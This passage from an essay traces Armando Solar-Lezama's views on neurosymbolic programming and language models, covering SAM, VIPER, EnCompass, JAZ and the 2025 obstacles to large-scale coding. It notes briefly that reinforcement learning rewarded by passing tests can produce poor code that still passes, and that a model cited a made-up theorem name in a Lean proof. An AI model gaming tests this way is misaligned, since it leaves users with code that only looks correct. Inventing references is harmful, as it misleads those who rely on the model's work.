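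The final network could use the marks as a code to reconstruct the full sequence, which would make it another black box. To prevent this, SAM lets each protein attach at no more than 0.18% of positions on average. When the researchers trained a separate network to recover the sequence from the marks, it got only 59% of the bases right.

SAM found 67.2% of cutting points when it used the laboratory measurements unchanged. In a faster version of the experiment, letting it adjust the measurements slightly during training raised its accuracy from 65.3% to 78.6%. SpliceAI was still more accurate overall. All the models did poorly on exons (the stretches a cell keeps) that evolved recently, though SAM did moderately better than the others.

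Researchers can also use SAM to answer questions that SpliceAI can't. One exon in the gene DNAH14 has cutting points too weak to stand out by themselves, and SAM attributes its correct prediction there mainly to two proteins attached inside the exon. The adjusted model predicted where proteins attach in living cells better than the original measurements did, without having trained on that data. This is good evidence that the marks' labels are still accurate.

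SAM fits the survey's broader definition of a neurosymbolic program, in which a rule may govern what passes between networks, though it isn't a synthesized program. Gupta and colleagues treated the final network mostly as an opaque box, so part of the explanation is still missing. SpliceAI's higher accuracy is also a problem for SAM, the readable model, because SpliceAI may have picked up real biology that SAM leaves out. Changing the places where the 79 proteins are thought to attach affected SpliceAI's predictions no more than changing other places.

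Making a model readable may not always reduce its accuracy. *Deciphering RNA splicing logic with interpretable machine learning* describes another readable model, which accurately predicted the results of several laboratory tests. The model also pointed to two previously unrecognized features that cause cells to skip an exon, and experiments then confirmed them.

### Later tests against neural networks

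These results date from 2018 to 2024 and mostly involve small problems, and people supplied much of the solution each time. They chose the inputs for VIPER's trees, the operations in the robots' rules and the proteins in SAM. In VIPER and the robot work, a trained network or classical controller also had to solve the task first. The results are therefore better evidence that programs can check or simplify what a network has learned than that they can replace neural learning.

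Another claim for programs was that they cope better than neural networks with unfamiliar situations. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Robust and Reliable Intelligent Systems* (Inala, 2022), a thesis Solar-Lezama supervised, lists this among their benefits. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) re-examined four papers that had reported this advantage, including one Solar-Lezama co-wrote, in which the learned program drove a car out of a parking space. They found that networks could generalize as well as the programs after simple changes to training.

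In a car-racing game, for instance, networks had crashed on every unfamiliar track while programs completed them. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs succeeded because they drove more slowly. When the researchers halved the reward for speed, most of the networks that learned a training track could also complete the new ones. Many networks never learned their training track, however. Only 13 of 30 learned one track, and 4 of 15 learned another. In a grid world, the researchers gave a small network limited observations like those available to the programs, plus its own previous action. After training on small grids, the network scored perfectly on four of five tasks on a 100-by-100 grid, compared with two for the programs.

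This weakens the claim about unfamiliar situations, but it doesn't affect VIPER's proofs. It isn't evidence for pure scaling either, because the networks improved when people gave them simpler designs, less distracting inputs or a more careful reward, not more data or parameters.

None of the original papers on VIPER, DreamCoder, the robot teams or SAM used a large language model as a baseline. *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?* (2024) applied language models to two of DreamCoder's domains, text editing and pen drawing. For text editing, the researchers prompted the model for an ordinary Python function that passes a few examples, so nobody had to design a special language first. For drawing, they still needed a small custom library, and they fine-tuned a model with 33 billion parameters.

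Newer work mixes the two approaches. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) takes up DreamCoder's idea of a growing library and compares the libraries people create with those of LLM-based models. *ReaComp* (2026) compiles an LLM's reasoning into symbolic solvers, much as VIPER turned a trained network into a tree.

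## How language models changed his position

In the interview where he described Sketch's shortcomings, Solar-Lezama told MIT CSAIL Alliances that the effect of deep learning on program synthesis had been "quite game changing". The transcript has no date, but he mentions ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022, and says that AlphaCode, a network that writes programs for coding competitions, came out "last summer". The interview probably took place in the first half of 2023 or just before it.

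A classic synthesizer needs a specification that spells out every detail. Solar-Lezama said neural networks had bridged the gap between such formal specifications and informal descriptions like natural language, whiteboard diagrams and pictures on napkins. They could also learn from the vast amount of code people had already written.

He thought automation already worked very well for small jobs, such as a script that moves some files around. ChatGPT would do a great job of writing a program to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and AlphaCode had scored above the median human contestant. But nobody could ask for Microsoft Word and get it, and he saw nothing in development to suggest that this was close.

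One reason was the size of modern applications. They can have millions of lines of code, and someone has to divide that code into parts that fit together without much repetition. The other reason was that designers of large software spend much of their time finding out what it should do, which requires talking to its future users and learning which trade-offs they can accept. He said machines might manage this "someday".

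He also pointed out that people can run, test and analyze code, whereas it is hard to check whether ordinary text is right. (Small errors also matter more in code, since a slightly wrong paragraph may still do its job.) At the time, he gave the ability to check code as a reason to combine networks with symbolic techniques such as verification. By 2026 he was giving much the same fact as a reason to expect the networks themselves to improve.

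### The obstacles listed in 2025

In a March 2025 analysis of large-scale programming, Gu and colleagues rated tasks by how much of the codebase a change affects, how hard the reasoning is and how much a human takes part. Most popular benchmarks covered single functions. Those that covered whole projects required only easy or moderately hard reasoning.

The paper names nine obstacles and matches them to directions for research. Eight of them appear here, with two that share a remedy in one row:

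| Obstacle | Example of what goes wrong | Direction proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring progress | Models may have seen the test problems in training | Better data |
| Using tools | Agents don't choose well when to use a debugger, or how | Building software tools into agents |
| Working with people | Vague requests leave many decisions to the model | Data from people, training in collaboration, support for human supervisors |
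| Planning ahead | Models repeat code instead of reusing what exists | Better environments for reinforcement learning, integration with development frameworks |
| Large codebases | Searches miss code that does the same thing but looks different | Search by meaning, integration with development frameworks |
| Understanding a whole codebase | Training to write code doesn't carry over to predicting what code does | Better data |
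| Rare languages and changing libraries | One model scored 83% in Python and 27% in the language D | Adapting models to specialized and fast-changing code |

The ninth obstacle is problems that need very difficult logic or differ greatly from the training data.

One of the paper's cases shows how much a request can leave out. Users of an astronomy library asked for a way to load data from a new file format. Human developers would normally add code to save data in the format as well as load it, but the models wrote only the loading code.

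Most of these remedies involve more data or more training, so they would suit an advocate of scaling. The obstacle about understanding a codebase is closest to Solar-Lezama's 2023 complaint that networks were weak at working out how lines of code affect each other. In the interview he wanted formal reasoning to make up for that weakness, but the paper he co-authored two years later proposes better data. Debuggers and program analyzers still matter in the paper, but mostly as tools that a language model should learn to use.

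Gu and colleagues were less optimistic about design. They believed the language models of the time couldn't plan a large system the way an experienced engineer does. They also warned that reinforcement learning can make this worse when the reward comes from passing tests, because ugly code can pass them too.

In MIT's article *Can AI really code?* (July 2025), Solar-Lezama said the new tools were far more powerful than any before them, but that there was "a long way to go" to the full promise of automation. He complained that popular accounts reduce software engineering to "the undergrad programming part", writing a little function to someone else's specification. He expected research to take "bites out of" each obstacle separately. His student Gu said in the same article that the goal is to amplify programmers, not replace them.

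### Who controls the workflow

EnCompass, a Python framework from December 2025, treats the language model as an unreliable part of an ordinary program. Li, Solar-Lezama and colleagues (2025) designed it for agents in which a programmer defines the workflow in code and a model carries out particular steps. Their main example is an agent that translates Java code into Python. The agent has a model outline each file and translate its methods, which are named blocks of code. The model then writes test inputs and the code to run both versions on them, and the agent compares the outputs.

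A model may answer the same request well once and badly the next time. The programmer therefore marks a "branchpoint" before each model call, where the run can split into several attempts, and records a score wherever the code can evaluate the run's progress. EnCompass searches the resulting tree of possible runs for one with a high score. The programmer can write the rest of the code as if the model never made a mistake.

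Searching step by step helps because errors accumulate over a long program. Suppose, for example, that a translation has 20 steps and the model has an independent 80% chance of getting each one right. A single run has a probability of 0.8^20, or about 1.2%, of being entirely right. Running the whole program 16 times raises the chance of at least one perfect run to about 17%. Trying each step 16 times and keeping a correct answer uses the same number of model calls, 320, and almost never fails.

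That assumes a perfect check after every step. When a check can miss mistakes, beam search is safer because it continues from several of the best partial translations in case the top one is wrong. On the first collection of code, Li and colleagues got their best results from beam search over both files and methods, although its lead over the runner-up could easily have been chance (p = 0.2).

Adding this search to an agent with 597 lines of core code took 75 new lines with EnCompass and 423 without it. The longer version also needed 20 new functions and obscured the simple loop of translating and testing.

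Accounts of the gain in accuracy differ. MIT News' *Helping AI agents search to get the best results* reports a boost of 15 to 40 percent across five collections of code, with 16 times as many model calls as the agent made without search. Caltech's *Helping AI Systems Recover from Mistakes and Find Optimal Solutions* reports a rise from 15 percent to 40 percent on several of them. The main text of the paper contains neither figure, only charts. The chart for the first collection has a scale from 40% to 80%, so accuracy there can't have started at 15%. A gain of 15 to 40 percentage points is at least compatible with the charts.

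"Accuracy" is also too strong a word for what the researchers measured, which was how often the Java and Python outputs matched on test inputs that the model had helped generate. These tests can miss a failing input, whereas Sketch's checker could establish that none existed. The work had a commercial sponsor, Asari AI, which Solar-Lezama lists as an affiliation alongside MIT.

He told MIT News that people need to learn how to build software that "leverages [language models'] strengths and works around their limitations". EnCompass works around those limitations with a program that a person wrote.

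EnCompass is less useful for agents that choose their own steps, because they have no fixed workflow in which a programmer could place branchpoints. Li, the lead author, told MIT News that one can simply search over whatever actions the model comes up with, so there is less need for a tool that changes how a program executes.

Nine months later, Solar-Lezama was the last author of *Harness as a Language* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes an agent of exactly that kind. The paper introduces JAZ, a framework in which the model controls the workflow by writing code as it goes. The code can call further copies of the model and handle the original request and the whole record of the work so far as ordinary data. The programmer adds constraints and monitoring, such as a spending limit or a check that the answer has the right form.

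The researchers wanted to know whether such a simple loop could replace the specialized systems that developers add to agents for long-term memory and self-improvement. One of their tests simulates a college student's semester in 1,284 tasks. An agent typically needs 3,000 to 5,000 model calls to finish, and the record grows far too long for the model to read at once. When the model runs out of room, it passes the remaining work and the complete record to a new copy of itself.

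On the 207 graded tasks that depend on something from more than 50 tasks earlier, JAZ scored 70% and Letta, a system built for long-term memory, scored 62%. A version of JAZ that couldn't handle its own record as data scored 32%. The gap was smaller on self-improvement, where JAZ scored 74% on the AppWorld benchmark and a specialized system scored 70%.

Sutton would probably like these results, since a general method beat systems that people had designed for the purpose. But some of the design had only moved into the prompt. When the model was about to run out of room, it received a message with instructions to delegate and a code template. The large gap on the memory test came from letting the model treat its history as a variable in a program, an idea that comes from programming languages and doesn't depend on a bigger network.

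### From small programs to checkable ones

Solar-Lezama's spring 2026 statements came between the two papers. In the April podcast, he rejected utopians, alarmists and skeptics alike. MIT CSAIL Alliances' summary doesn't give his reasons for rejecting each group, but his other points suggest some of them. He said that "vibe coding", in which people describe what they want and let a model write the code, was transforming daily productivity for those who already knew how to program, which is difficult to reconcile with the skeptics' view. His warnings about AI agents conflict with the utopian view. He said that major vulnerabilities remained even though developers had patched the simple attacks, and that organizations using agents in high-stakes settings without understanding the risks were taking a gamble they shouldn't take yet.

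Neurosymbolic programming appears in the summary only as an emerging technology. This description shows neither a renewed endorsement nor a retreat.

He told the podcast, in remarks that Woods reported in May, that introductory courses concentrate on work that is easy to grade, which is also the work models are learning fastest. He said graduates will have to supervise from their first day, so they will need the kind of experience people used to gain on the job. To be a partner to the model, he said, "you have to be at its level".

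In 2023 Solar-Lezama had divided programming into small and large. Three years later he divided it by whether someone could check the work quickly. The two divisions lead to different expectations. Translating a million lines of old code is a huge job, but much of it is easy to check because the results can be compared with the old program's. Choosing an interface that other programmers will still find convenient in five years may take only a few lines, but nobody can tell today whether the choice was right. Woods lists design, thinking about scale and architectural judgment as the skills that will continue to matter, which is close to what Solar-Lezama had said about large software in 2023.

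His earlier forecast was too cautious about language models. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though that is still far less work than building an application like Word. The progress came largely from language models trained on code, the kind of system he was already discussing in 2023.

In 2025, Gu and colleagues observed that users had not seen improvements to match the rapid gains on benchmarks such as SWE-Bench, which tests whether models can fix reported problems in real projects. They attributed the gap partly to qualities that automated tests don't measure well, such as clean code.

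That gap is roughly what Solar-Lezama's distinction would predict. It may not last, because if a benchmark could grade such qualities quickly, developers could train on it. But better grading would do little about his other reason for caution in 2023, which was that it is hard to find out what people want from a program.

### Who gets the credit

Formal proofs are about as easy to check as any work, so they are a good place to ask whether the model or the symbolic software deserves the credit. Gu and colleagues describe a model that tried to prove, in the proof language Lean, that there are infinitely many primes of the form 6k + 1. It picked the right classical theorem but made up a name for it. Lean's checker rejects such a proof, however plausible it looks.

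By 2025, researchers had verified a whole compiler for most of the C language, but such work was still not mainstream. Gu and colleagues distinguished proofs of a few key properties, such as the absence of memory errors, from full verification, in which someone must first specify everything the software should do. They thought language models could make it feasible to verify more code, especially for properties that need simpler reasoning.

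When a model writes a proof that passes the checker, an advocate of scaling can credit the model, because it found the proof. An advocate of neurosymbolic methods can reply that a proof that only looks convincing would be worth very little. The checker lets people trust the proof without following every step, although they still have to read what it claims.

One side is explaining where the proof came from, and the other why anyone should believe it. The checker may also have contributed to the model's ability. If models improve fastest where answers are easy to check, as Solar-Lezama argues, then a proof checker is an excellent source of training rewards.

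A checker also differs from the kind of built-in knowledge that Sutton warned about. It contains the rules for a valid proof but no methods for finding one, much as a chess program has to contain the rules of chess. Using a checker is therefore consistent with advocating scaling.

The labels do little to distinguish the two sides here. Chaudhuri writes that language-model agents can count as "an instance" of neurosymbolic program synthesis if they run and analyze the code they generate and use the results to guide further code. This fits the 2021 survey's definition, since a network connected to a Python interpreter combines a neural component with a symbolic one. But it also covers nearly every serious coding agent, including products of the companies that have spent the most on scale. By this standard, someone who believes in pure scaling and lets a model run its own tests is already doing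 neurosymbolic AI, so the two sides no longer disagree.

They still disagree about what people end up relying on. When an agent writes a payroll program, the company runs that program, and its staff can read and test it no matter what wrote it. When an agent answers the company's email, the network makes each decision, even if it runs some code along the way. Solar-Lezama originally argued that what a system learns should take the form of a program, and only the payroll case fits that.

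*Schema* (2026) describes an agent that comes closer to this older idea. A language model explores an unfamiliar environment and writes its understanding as a program. Ordinary software checks the program against recorded interactions, and the agent plans by searching inside the program, which uses no real actions. It then carries out the plan one action at a time. If something happens that the program didn't predict, the agent stops and revises the program, much as Sketch makes another proposal when an input fails. People can inspect what the agent has learned about the environment because it is written in code, although the model that wrote the code remains opaque.

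There is also disagreement about how much of the structure people should fix in advance. In EnCompass a programmer writes the workflow, while in JAZ the model writes it. Solar-Lezama is an author of both papers, but they use different tasks, so they don't settle which approach works better. A direct test would give both kinds of agent the same tasks with increasingly capable models. If the pure scaling view is right, any advantage of the handwritten workflow should shrink as the models improve, and eventually the workflow should make the results worse.
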